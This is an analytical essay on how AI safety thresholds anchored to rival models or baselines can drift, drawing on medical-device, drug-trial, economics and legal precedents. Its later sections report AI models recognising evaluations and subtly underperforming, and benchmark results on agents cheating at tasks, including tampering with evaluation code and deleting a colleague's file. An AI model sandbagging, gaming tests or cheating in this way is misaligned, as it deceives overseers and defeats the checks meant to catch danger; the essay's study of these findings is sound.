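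So the ASR XL is only partly an example of creep. Other hips had improved so much that a new hip exactly matching the ASR XL's oldest ancestors would also have been a bad one. A frozen anchor would not have helped if it was one of those three ancestors, but a comparison with the hips surgeons were using would have helped a great deal. When the Australian joint registry compared the ASR with all conventional hip replacements, its high failure rate was apparent after nine months.

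#### Do flaws pass from one device to the next?

A manufacturer can still use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has ordered it off the market. Several studies have examined what happens when manufacturers do this.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Manufacturers had typically compared a new mesh with one about four and a half years older, but the chains of comparisons led back to only six meshes from before 1976. Of the 74 new meshes with usable records, 12 were descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. The records don't establish whether those 12 had the same flaws.

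*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) provides stronger evidence. It started with 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices based on such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

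A ban on recalled predicates would solve only part of this problem. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, the FDA compared a new device with one whose faults were not yet known. The difficulty would be greater for AI companies, because they often replace a model within months.

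*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which manufacturers recalled 11.4%. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled, although fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, possibly because problems with an older predicate have had more time to emerge. Other differences between the devices could also explain this result.

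#### How strong is the evidence of creep?

These studies give good evidence that flaws can pass from one device to the next, but none shows that risk grows along a chain of devices, as it does in the 1.4 example. Researchers would need to compare failure rates across successive generations to show that, but the Institute of Medicine found that data on how devices perform after they go on sale were too poor to be useful.

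*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* offers some contrary evidence. It used the similarity of devices' texts as a rough measure of how close each device was to its predicate, and found little sign that the FDA's standard had changed since 2003. This is only mildly reassuring, because a standard that allows the same small difference every time still lets differences accumulate.

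Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared the two routes to market across 28,556 devices. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The FDA generally reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous kinds of device, so these figures don't show that comparison works better than direct assessment. The direct route is also less demanding than it sounds. Redberg points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that premarket approval doesn't always involve a randomised trial.

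The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) route with one that assesses safety directly, although it did not think that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis and argued that long use in hospitals gives some confidence in the older devices. Fifteen years later the route is still in use and now applies to AI as well. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all the AI-enabled devices on the US market came through it, many with little or no clinical evaluation.

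### Drugs that are almost as good as the last one

Drug researchers worry about a similar process, which they call biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no more than a chosen margin worse than an existing one. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* that a slightly inferior treatment can pass such a trial and then become the comparison for the next.

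Suppose a drug cures 80% of patients, 40% would recover without treatment, and the margin is 10 percentage points. If four new drugs in a row were each worse than the last by the full margin, the fourth would cure 40%, which is no better than no treatment. The trials might not reveal this. *Through the looking glass* notes that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check that either treatment works, so two useless drugs can pass as equivalent. A placebo group would provide that check, but withholding a proven treatment is often unethical.

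#### Why a well-run trial makes creep unlikely

A drug company has to do more than show that its drug's measured result is within the margin. It has to show that the true difference is very unlikely to be larger. By convention, a drug that is worse by exactly the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The chance that four such drugs pass in a row is:

0.025⁴ ≈ 1 in 2.6 million

A trial is more likely to pass a worse drug when the loss is smaller. A trial large enough to give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing would pass a drug that is worse by half the margin about 37% of the time. Four such drugs in a row would have about a 1 in 55 chance of all passing, and if they did, the cure rate would fall from 80% to 60%. This would require every new drug to be worse than the one before it, but some will be better.

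The protection depends on how well researchers run the trial. If patients in each group take the other group's treatment, the groups' results become more alike, and a worse drug looks equivalent. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly passing a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If it rises to 10%, the chance of passing four bad drugs in a row goes from 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 10,000.

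Researchers have a reason to choose a large margin, because a smaller one requires a larger and more expensive trial. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent the average effect of treatments from declining. A margin limits how much worse any one drug can be, but it does not ensure that gains elsewhere make up for the losses.

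AI benchmarks don't usually put the burden of proof on the developer in this way. On AILuminate, a model whose true rate is exactly at the edge of a grade has about an even chance of getting the better one. The chance that four such models in a row would all get the better grade is about 1 in 16. If a benchmark required the same confidence as a drug trial, a developer would have to be well within the limit to pass, and creep would be far less likely.

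The closest medical parallel to an AI company's updates comes from software that uses machine learning. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated automatic rules for approving a manufacturer's updates. It assumed that the manufacturer could propose any change, including harmful ones, and that the patient population stayed the same. Biocreep was frequent under the simplest rules. More careful rules made it much less likely and were still nearly as good at recognising real improvements, so a regulator can reduce biocreep without blocking many more useful updates.

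#### Keeping the first comparison

Under typical guidelines for drug trials, a new drug should preserve at least half of the existing treatment's benefit. The effect of this rule depends greatly on which treatment is used for comparison. In the example, the original drug cures 40 percentage points more patients than no treatment. If each new drug has to keep at least half the benefit of the one before it, the benefit can fall to 20 points, then 10, then 5. The benefit can't fall below 20 points if every new drug is compared with the original instead.

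*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine-prevention drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the placebo trials of the comparison drug. That provides a check, but it assumes that a placebo would have the same effect today as it did in those trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the chain of comparisons. To find how far a course of treatment can be shortened, it proposes testing all the lengths in one trial instead of comparing each with the last.

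AI developers can fairly easily run a five-year-old model on today's test if somebody has kept a copy, whereas drug researchers can't always give patients a placebo. If a developer published how its new model compares with both its previous model and its first one, any gradual decline in safety would be easy to see.

### The world before AI and the world with it

For many of the most serious dangers, the comparison is with what people could do without the new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, separates a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available.

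A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a novice with 2023 technology has a 1% chance of making a biological weapon, and each new model raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose also that a company is allowed to release a model if it adds less than 0.5 points.

| Model | Novice's chance of success | Added to pre-AI baseline | Added to post-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
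| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points (passes) | 0.4 points (passes) |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.8 points (fails) | 0.4 points (passes) |
| Third | 2.2% | 1.2 points (fails) | 0.4 points (passes) |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 1.6 points (fails) | 0.4 points (passes) |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 2.0 points (fails) | 0.4 points (passes) |

With a post-AI baseline, all five companies can release their models and truthfully report that each added little, even though the novice's chance has tripled. Only the first model passes with a pre-AI baseline.

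Under a pre-AI baseline, if a sixth company built a model no more capable than the fifth company's, it would fail by a wide margin, even though withholding it might protect nobody. A company that reports its result against only one baseline leaves out something important. The pre-AI baseline measures how much danger AI has added in total, which is what the public cares about, while the post-AI baseline measures how much difference one release will make, which matters to the company deciding on it.

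Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The third recommendation is the hardest to follow because once five models are on the market, particularly if anyone can download them, no single company can bring the total risk back down.

Koessler and colleagues ask whether a post-AI baseline should also include the models that a company expects its competitors to release. If it did, each company could justify being reckless by predicting that the others would be, and the baseline would rise before anyone had released anything.

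### OpenAI's anchor in 2021

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses a pre-AI baseline for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

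Because of the date in this definition, OpenAI can't argue that a model is harmless because its previous model, or a competitor's, already gives the same help. If ten companies release equally dangerous models, each still reaches the second tier.

The tier below has no date. It covers models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and the first tier for cyberattacks also refers to publicly available resources. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and anyone can download an open-weight model, so a reader could take either phrase to include AI. The framework therefore fixes the baseline for one tier, while the baseline for others could change whenever somebody publishes a model.

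#### Reconstructing an old world

The 2021 comparison gets harder to carry out each year. The most direct test would give one group of novices the new model and another group only 2021 tools, then compare how far each group got on a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. But the search engines of 2021 no longer exist in that form, and much of what people find online is now written by AI. The volunteers are different too, since a biology student in 2026 may have spent years learning from chatbots, and researchers can't remove that knowledge for the test.

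Researchers can instead estimate the old level of risk from historical records, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. This works best for common events such as cyberattacks. Biological attacks are very rare, so there were few to count even in 2021. New incidents don't help much, because the attackers may have used AI.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not account for everything else that has changed. Suppose novices succeeded 2% of the time with 2021 tools. Suppose also that by 2026, cheaper laboratory equipment would have raised that to 5% without any AI, and a new model raises it to 8%.

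- Compared with 2021, the increase is 6 percentage points.
- Compared with 2026 without AI, it is 3 points.

Using the frozen baseline means attributing the whole increase to the model, although cheaper equipment caused half of it. Changes in the industry can also hide a model's effect. If better controls on dangerous materials had reduced the novices' success rate without AI to 1%, and the model raised it to 4%, the increase since 2021 would be only 2 points although the model had added 3.

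Overstating the model's effect may be reasonable. If novices have become more dangerous for any reason, there is a case for requiring stronger safeguards on everything that helps them. But a company would then have to restrict its model partly because of what equipment makers had done, and it may not accept that for long.

A frozen anchor lasts longer if somebody measures it while the tools of the period are still available. Results from a group working with 2021 tools remain usable after those tools are gone, provided the researchers recorded the task, participants and rules in enough detail for others to repeat the test with a new model. A company that recorded only the date would have to rely increasingly on expert opinion, even as the experts' memory of the period faded.

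### Why a fixed number doesn't stay fixed

A numerical limit such as 1% doesn't depend on anybody's memory of 2021, but it can come to allow much more harm than it did when it was set. The simplest reason is that people use AI more. If a chatbot with a 1% violation rate goes from one billion responses a month to ten billion, its monthly violations rise from 10 million to 100 million, and it still meets the limit.

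Each violation can also become more serious. A weak model that breaks the rules on cyberattacks may produce a script that doesn't work. A model in OpenAI's second tier for cyberattacks can automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. To keep total harm constant, a regulator would have to divide the limit by the growth in both:

new limit = old limit ÷ (growth in responses × growth in harm per violation)

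If responses grow tenfold and the average harm doubles, a limit of 1% has to fall to 0.05% to keep total harm the same. A regulator might not want to lower it that much, since ten times as many responses probably also bring more benefits. But a regulator that keeps the limit at 1% is choosing to accept 20 times as much harm, and may not realize it.

#### When models know the test

A limit on test results also weakens if models learn to recognise the test. This can happen because prompts leak into the training data, or because a model can tell from a prompt's style that somebody is testing it. If it never breaks the rules on prompts that it recognises, then:

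measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of prompts recognised)

Chatbot B has a true rate of 2%. If it recognised half the prompts, its measured rate would be 1%, and it would pass the absolute limit it used to fail. If the reference model also recognised half, B's ratio would still be 1. But if the testers had frozen a reference model from before the leak, B's ratio would fall to 0.5, and its grade would rise to Very Good. Freezing the reference protects a relative threshold against industry-wide drift but leaves it as vulnerable to leaks as an absolute threshold.

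OpenAI's framework treats this kind of awareness as a danger in itself. Its lowest tier for loss of control already covers models that can understand, if prompted, that they are being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Models in the second tier can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. Raman and colleagues also single out evaluation deception as a cross-cutting risk, because a model that deceives its testers could hide any other dangerous ability.

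Replacing a leaked test can change how demanding a limit is, even if the number stays the same. For example, a maximum violation rate of 1% is stricter if the new prompts are harder. To keep the limit equivalent, testers would have to run both tests on models that they are confident didn't recognise the old prompts, then adjust the number based on the results.

A finding that a model is below a capability threshold can go out of date without any leak. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model and building better software around it. A model that was below the threshold at release may therefore cross it a year later, even if the model itself hasn't changed, and a company that tests only before release would miss this.

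#### When the owner changes the number

Whoever set a limit can usually rewrite it, as several AI companies have done with their safety frameworks. A revision can weaken a policy without changing any of its numbers. Stelling and colleagues note that the second version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the evidence its monitoring should draw on, such as attempted misuse and continued testing, whereas the third refers only to "post-market monitoring".

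OpenAI's legal team oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI presents significant ones to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It promises to publish those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so a limit could be looser for up to a month before the public found out. OpenAI would have to disclose and explain a change to its anchor from 2021 to 2026. But the phrase "publicly available information" can come to cover more dangerous help while the framework's text stays the same, and the promise to publish changes would not apply.

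## Do relative grades pull developers towards the middle?

Developers who know where a threshold lies can build their models to meet it, so the choice of threshold can affect how safe the whole industry becomes. If customers and regulators reward only a model's grade, a developer gains nothing by improving the model within that grade. This could lead to a race to the middle, in which developers settle at a typical level of safety rather than try to be much safer than their rivals. Under a simple relative threshold, this happens only if the safest developers give up their lead, and the AI results published so far show large gaps between developers.

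### What a better grade is worth

Suppose a chatbot would have six times the reference model's violation rate if its developer did no safety work, and each halving of that rate costs $10 million. The cost of reaching a given ratio to the reference rate is then:

cost = $10 million × log₂(6 ÷ ratio)

The logarithm is the number of halvings. Suppose also that the developer's revenue depends only on the chatbot's AILuminate grade, and that the reference rate is 2%. The revenues below are invented.

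| Grade | Highest ratio that earns it | Cost | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No limit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fair | Just under 3 | $10m | $15m | $5m |
| Good | Just under 1.5 | $20m | $40m | $20m |
| Very Good | 0.5 | $35.8m | $50m | $14.2m |
| Excellent | 0.05 | $69.1m | $60m | −$9.1m |

The developer makes the most money just inside the Good band, where its chatbot breaks the rules almost one and a half times as often as the reference model. Lowering that ratio from 1.4 to 0.6 would prevent more than half of the remaining violations, but it would cost the developer another $12.2 million and the grade would still be Good.

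If Very Good brought in at least $15.8 million more than Good, instead of $10 million, the developer would go on to 0.5 and stop there. Changing the revenues can change which boundary the developer stops at, but it never makes stopping between boundaries profitable.

Real developers can't aim this precisely at a secret test, so a developer that aimed for 1.49 could easily end up with a Fair. A cautious developer would leave a margin, and would want a larger margin if the test were more uncertain.

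### Who sets the anchor

In that example, the reference rate stayed at 2% whatever the developer did. The incentives change if the reference rate comes from the developers' own results.

Suppose testers set each year's threshold from the previous year's violation rates, and developers do just enough to pass. The three invented chatbots start with violation rates of 0.4% (A), 2% (B) and 7% (C). A chatbot with no safety work would have a rate of 12%. The table shows the rate that all three eventually reach under each of two rules.

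| Anchor | "No worse than the anchor" | "No more than 1.5 times the anchor", after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Best of the three | 0.4% | 1.35% |
| Worst of the three | 7% | 12% (no safety work) |
| Outsiders with a rate of 2% | 2% | 3% |

Under the first rule, grading developers against the average produces a race to the middle, grading them against the best model produces a race to the top, and grading them against the worst produces a race to the bottom. Under the second, the allowance of 1.5 compounds every year unless outsiders set the anchor. After three years, developers anchored to their own average do hardly any safety work. A rule that required a chatbot to have at most half the average rate would have the opposite effect, and rates would fall until developers decided the grade no longer justified another halving.

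The race to the middle also depends on A letting its rate rise from 0.4% to 3.1%. A would do this only if it saved money, for example by cutting back on monitoring or refusing fewer requests. If A's safety comes from training it has already paid for, it has little reason to undo that training. If no developer lets its rate rise, the same rule produces a race to the top. C has to improve to 3.1% in the first year, which lowers the average to 1.8%. B and C then have to match that, which lowers the average to 1.4%, and both gradually approach A's 0.4%.

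For most large commercial models, AILuminate's reference comes from other developers' models. Google is a partial exception because it makes both the commercial Gemini models and the small open model Gemma. In principle, Google could improve Gemini's grade by letting Gemma get worse, but it wouldn't gain much because the third-best small open model would then set the reference.

### Prizes for beating a rival

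Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they asked whether firms should pay workers for what they produce or for producing more than their colleagues. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed a contest between two workers with one prize for the winner and a smaller one for the loser. Each worker adds effort until:

cost of a little more effort = gap between the prizes × rise in the chance of winning

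If the winner gets $20 million more than the loser, and extra safety work would raise a developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, the developer should be willing to pay up to $1 million for that work.

Lazear and Rosen showed that, for workers who don't mind risk, a contest with the right prizes produces the same effort as paying for output. A bonus for beating a fixed standard does too. Relative thresholds are therefore not inherently weaker incentives than absolute ones. The strength of either incentive depends on how much more the better result pays and how much extra effort improves the odds of getting it.

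The case for comparing workers rests on luck that they share. If a supervisor marks everyone harshly, or the whole firm has a bad year, both contestants suffer equally and the comparison is unaffected. But each contestant also has luck of their own, and a comparison includes two people's luck instead of one's. Measured as variances, the noise is:

- in a comparison: 2 × individual luck
- against a fixed standard: shared luck + individual luck

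A relative grade is therefore less noisy than an absolute one only when shared luck varies more than individual luck. Holmstrom (1982) concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing workers is useful only for extracting information.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz say in *Prizes and incentives* that relative pay has the advantage of adjusting automatically when conditions change for everybody. This is useful to an employer, since no worker is to blame for a shared setback. It can be a serious drawback for AI safety, because the grades stay the same when every model becomes more dangerous at once. Relative grades are better suited to judging how hard a developer has tried than whether its model is safe enough.

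#### Paying for every improvement

Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposed a way to make regulated monopolies cut their costs. A monopoly has little reason to economise if the regulator lowers its price whenever its costs fall. Under Shleifer's scheme, each firm's price depends on the costs of other identical firms, so each has an incentive to cut its own costs by the socially efficient amount.

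A safety regulator could charge each developer $5 million for every percentage point its violation rate is above its rivals' average, and pay it the same amount for every point below.

| Model | Violation rate | Rivals' average | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 4.5% | Receives $20.5m |
| B | 2% | 3.7% | Receives $8.5m |
| C | 7% | 1.2% | Pays $29m |

The payments always balance, so the scheme needs no public money. An improvement of one point is worth $5 million to any of the three developers, so none of them reaches a threshold where the incentive to improve stops. The regulator still has to choose the fee, and developers will do too little safety work if the fee is lower than the harm that a percentage point of violations causes. The developers' products also have to be similar enough to compare.

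#### Collusion and sabotage

Lazear and Rosen assume that the contestants "do not communicate with each other or collude", and their result suggests why they need this assumption. Two equally able workers put in the same effort, so each wins half the time. If they agreed to put in no effort, each would still win half the time, and both would be better off.

Shleifer's scheme has the same weakness when a regulator applies it to safety. If all three developers let their violation rates rise by two percentage points, every payment in the table would stay the same. Since only a few companies build the most capable models, each could notice that the others had stopped improving, and they could reach this outcome without meeting in secret.

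A developer can also gain by making its rivals look worse. If A publicised a jailbreak that raised B's rate by two points, A's rivals' average would rise by one point and A would receive another $5 million. Some of this might be useful, since publicity can force B to fix a real flaw. A more likely harm is that A will keep a new safeguard to itself, because sharing it would improve its rivals' scores, whereas under a fixed limit A would lose nothing by sharing it.

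### Bunching at a fixed limit

A fixed limit that rewards companies only for passing also encourages them to do just enough to pass. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) measured this in the car industry. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars rises in steps, so a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon incurs a tax of $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 incurs $5,400. They found significantly more cars just on the lower-tax side of these steps than expected by chance, and the best-selling cars were the most likely to be there.

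Carmakers also responded to steps that involved no tax. Fuel-economy labels show whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.49 miles per gallon is labelled 29 and one that gets 29.50 is labelled 30. Sallee and Slemrod found evidence that carmakers adjusted cars to get the higher number. They calculated that society lost more than it gained from the small adjustments carmakers made around the tax steps.

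*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found a similar pattern among refrigerators sold in the US between 2003 and 2010. Most models either just met the legal minimum for efficiency or just qualified for ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label, and few did much better than the label required.

The government raised the label's requirement twice, from using 10% less electricity than the legal maximum to 15% less in 2004 and 20% less in 2008. Each time, manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement and dropped those that didn't. Bunching therefore isn't always a failure, because regulators who can raise a limit that companies want to meet can move a large part of the market in a year or so. But Houde thinks manufacturers may hold back innovations so that the next requirement will be more lenient.

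Companies bunch at a threshold because rewards jump there, and this can happen whether the threshold is relative or absolute. Relative thresholds add another problem when they are based on the results of the companies being graded, because the threshold then moves with the companies that gather at it.

### Have AI developers converged?

AILuminate's published English grades are not enough to determine whether developers respond in this way, because the developers of the graded models had little chance to react to the benchmark. The grades also don't show whether a model graded Good has a ratio of 0.6 or 1.4.

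More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. It covers 20 models and averages the results across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

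| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and even among Google's models the highest rate was nearly eight times the lowest. These gaps show no sign of convergence. Lazear and Rosen's formula suggests one reason a ranking might not close them. A developer with a 60% cheating rate could halve it and still be far behind the leaders, so it gains little by improving if customers care only about who is near the top.

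The results are also uncertain. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If a tester used that model as the reference on AILuminate's scale, Gemini 4 Neon would be graded Fair using the measured rate, Good using the top of the interval and Poor using the bottom.

A developer's position also depends on the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Three of the models in the table were closer together in Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against chemical misuse. Attack success rates were 1.4% for Astra, 2.3% for Sol and 5.7% for Neon, a fourfold range compared with a tenfold range for cheating. Developers may be under more pressure to prevent chemical attacks, but three models from two companies are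 too few to establish that.

#### Changes over time

A single set of results can't show convergence, because convergence is a change over time. The gap between the best and worst models could have been twice as large a year earlier. Anthropic's results suggest improvement, since Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. But both results came out before anybody could have responded to the tracker.

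The UK's AI Security Institute tested successive OpenAI models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs for each. Chance could easily explain differences that small, so they show little sign of progress or decline. Claude 4.7 Opus was fairly close, at 9.1%. These rates would fit a race to the middle, but they would also fit developers who used similar methods and hadn't yet solved the problem. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

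OpenAI's later models scored about 1% on Gray Swan's test, but the two tests use different tasks, so the figures don't show how much the company improved. To measure convergence, a tester would have to run the same private test on each developer's old and new models and check whether the gaps between developers shrank. The tester would also need a comparison, such as a hazard that nobody grades, to tell whether grading caused the change.

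Low scores can also depend on how hard the test is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. It reports that models with cheating rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A group of models could therefore look equally safe on an easy test and differ widely in real use. Models could also score differently on a test but be similarly safe in real use, if the test happens to include shortcuts that only some of them recognise.

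### Rewards that don't depend on a grade

Gray Swan publishes percentages instead of grades, so a customer can see the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index with a continuous score, intended to help people choose models. The index measures both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, so a developer can't get a top score by refusing everything. Continuous scores have no grade boundaries, but a large customer can create a cutoff by buying only from developers above a certain score.

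Customers have their own reasons to avoid some unsafe models. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A company whose agents do this will lose business whatever its grade. But a customer who wants help with fraud won't complain when a chatbot provides it. The pull towards the middle is probably strongest for harms like fraud, which fall on people other than the customer, because developers have fewer reasons to do better than the grade requires.

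A developer may also lose money through lawsuits or lost trust when its system causes harm. Suppose the chatbot from the first example receives a million hazardous requests over its lifetime. Lowering its ratio from 1.4 to 0.6 cuts its violation rate from 2.8% to 1.2%, which prevents 16,000 violations for $12.2 million. The reduction is worthwhile if an average violation costs the developer more than about $760, even though the grade doesn't change.

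#### The tugs without working radios

Courts can also hold a company liable when it has been as careful as most of its competitors. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The tugs' radio receivers belonged to the masters and weren't working, so the masters missed a forecast that would have given them reason to shelter. Four other tows did take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that most of the industry hadn't adopted receivers.

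The judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but is never the measure of reasonable care, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". He also wrote that some precautions are so important that a company is at fault for omitting them even if every other company omits them too.

That principle went further than the case required. Hand found that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, because one company supplied them and the others didn't. He held that the company that thought them necessary was right and the others were "too slack". In effect, he used the most careful operator as the anchor. US courts have cited Hand's judgment as recently as 2023, and they generally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence.

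An AI developer that matches its typical rival could therefore still be liable if a better safeguard was available. But the cost of that safeguard would matter. Hand stressed that a suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. The same argument would be harder to make about a safeguard as expensive as OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models.

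## What does "low risk" tell a decision-maker?

Customers, regulators and insurers seldom see all the evidence behind a safety decision, so they often have to act on a summary such as "low risk". The phrase can mean at least five different things. One of these claims can be true of a model when the others are false, and a claim that is enough for one decision may be useless for another.

| What "low risk" may mean | What would make it false | Decision it can support |
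|---|---|---|
| Lower than rivals' risk | A rival does as well or better in a fair comparison | Which product to buy |
| Little added to existing risk | The model helps many people do harm who would otherwise have failed | Whether to release a model when similar ones are already available |
| Below a fixed limit | The estimated risk, with a margin for error, exceeds the limit | Whether to permit or insure the model |
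| Below a capability threshold | Somebody gets the model to show the dangerous ability | Whether to release it without extra safeguards |
| No evidence of harm found | The developer already had such evidence | Whether to move on to a larger trial |

A buyer who has already decided to use a chatbot can act on a relative safety claim. For example, an AILuminate grade of Very Good means that a chatbot has at most half the reference model's violation rate. But that grade isn't enough for a hospital to decide whether to use a chatbot at all, because even the best one on the market may give worse advice than the hospital's nurses.

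The last claim is the weakest because it describes the testing rather than the model. A developer that ran ten tests and one that ran ten million can both make it truthfully. It also remains true of a dangerous model until a test finds the danger.

### Half as many failures as a rival

Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10,000 risky requests, half its rival's rate, and gets 10 million such requests a day:

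10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 failures a day

With the same traffic, the rival would fail 2,000 times a day, so the chatbot really is safer per request.

Whether 1,000 failures a day is low depends on what happens after each one. They add up to 365,000 a year, and the table shows what that could mean in three invented cases.

| Type of failure | Assumed consequence | Result over a year |
|---|---|---|
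| Cruel jokes | No physical harm | 365,000 insults and no deaths |
| Bad medical advice | 1 failure in 1,000 leads to a death | 365 deaths |
| Help with a terrorist attack | 1 failure in 10 million leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people | 365 deaths on average, from one attack every 27 years |

The last two cases have the same expected number of deaths, but an insurer would treat them very differently. It could price coverage for the medical deaths after a year or two of claims. The terrorism policy might bring in premiums for decades without a claim and then bankrupt the company.

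Before anyone calls the failure rate low, they need to know the average harm per failure and the worst plausible harm.

### How people respond to "half the risk"

Medical researchers have tested how people react to relative and absolute versions of the same figures. Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, reviewed 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. On average, people thought a treatment's benefit was larger, and were more easily persuaded to accept it, when they read the relative reduction in risk than when they read the absolute reduction. Health professionals reacted much as the public did.

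This doesn't seem to happen because people find relative figures harder to understand. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings tables*, a trial protocol by some of the same researchers, summarises the review as finding that people understood relative and absolute reductions equally well but still perceived the relative ones as misleadingly large.

Even doctors can respond very differently to relative and absolute descriptions of the same benefit. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug to prevent a fatal heart attack or stroke. Of the 132 who read that the drug would cut the ten-year risk of such a death by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Of another 136 who read that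 it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit, 18% said they would. For a second patient at higher risk, the shares were 86% and 16%.

The experiment changed two things at once, since one group read about a relative fall in the risk of dying and the other about an absolute rise in the chance of survival. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap to the relative format.

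The public may not pay much attention to the size of a relative claim either. In the randomised study *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, the size of the reduction had little effect on people's responses, whether or not the researchers told them the baseline risk. If customers read AI safety claims the same way, a chatbot advertised as "20% safer" could sell almost as well as one advertised as "50% safer".

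Switching to absolute percentages wouldn't fully solve the problem for AI. The chatbot with half its rival's failure rate is 99.99% reliable and the rival is 99.98% reliable, which makes the difference look trivial even though it amounts to 1,000 failures a day. Akl and colleagues found that for medical tests, people understood natural frequencies, such as 15 in 100, better than percentages. "1,000 failures a day instead of 2,000" similarly uses counts, and it also reflects how much the system is used. None of these experiments involved AI, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown.

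Relative figures are still useful. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk Reduction in systematic reviews* notes that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. If a filter halves failures in testing, a hospital that knows the failure rate among its own patients can apply the same reduction to that rate.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

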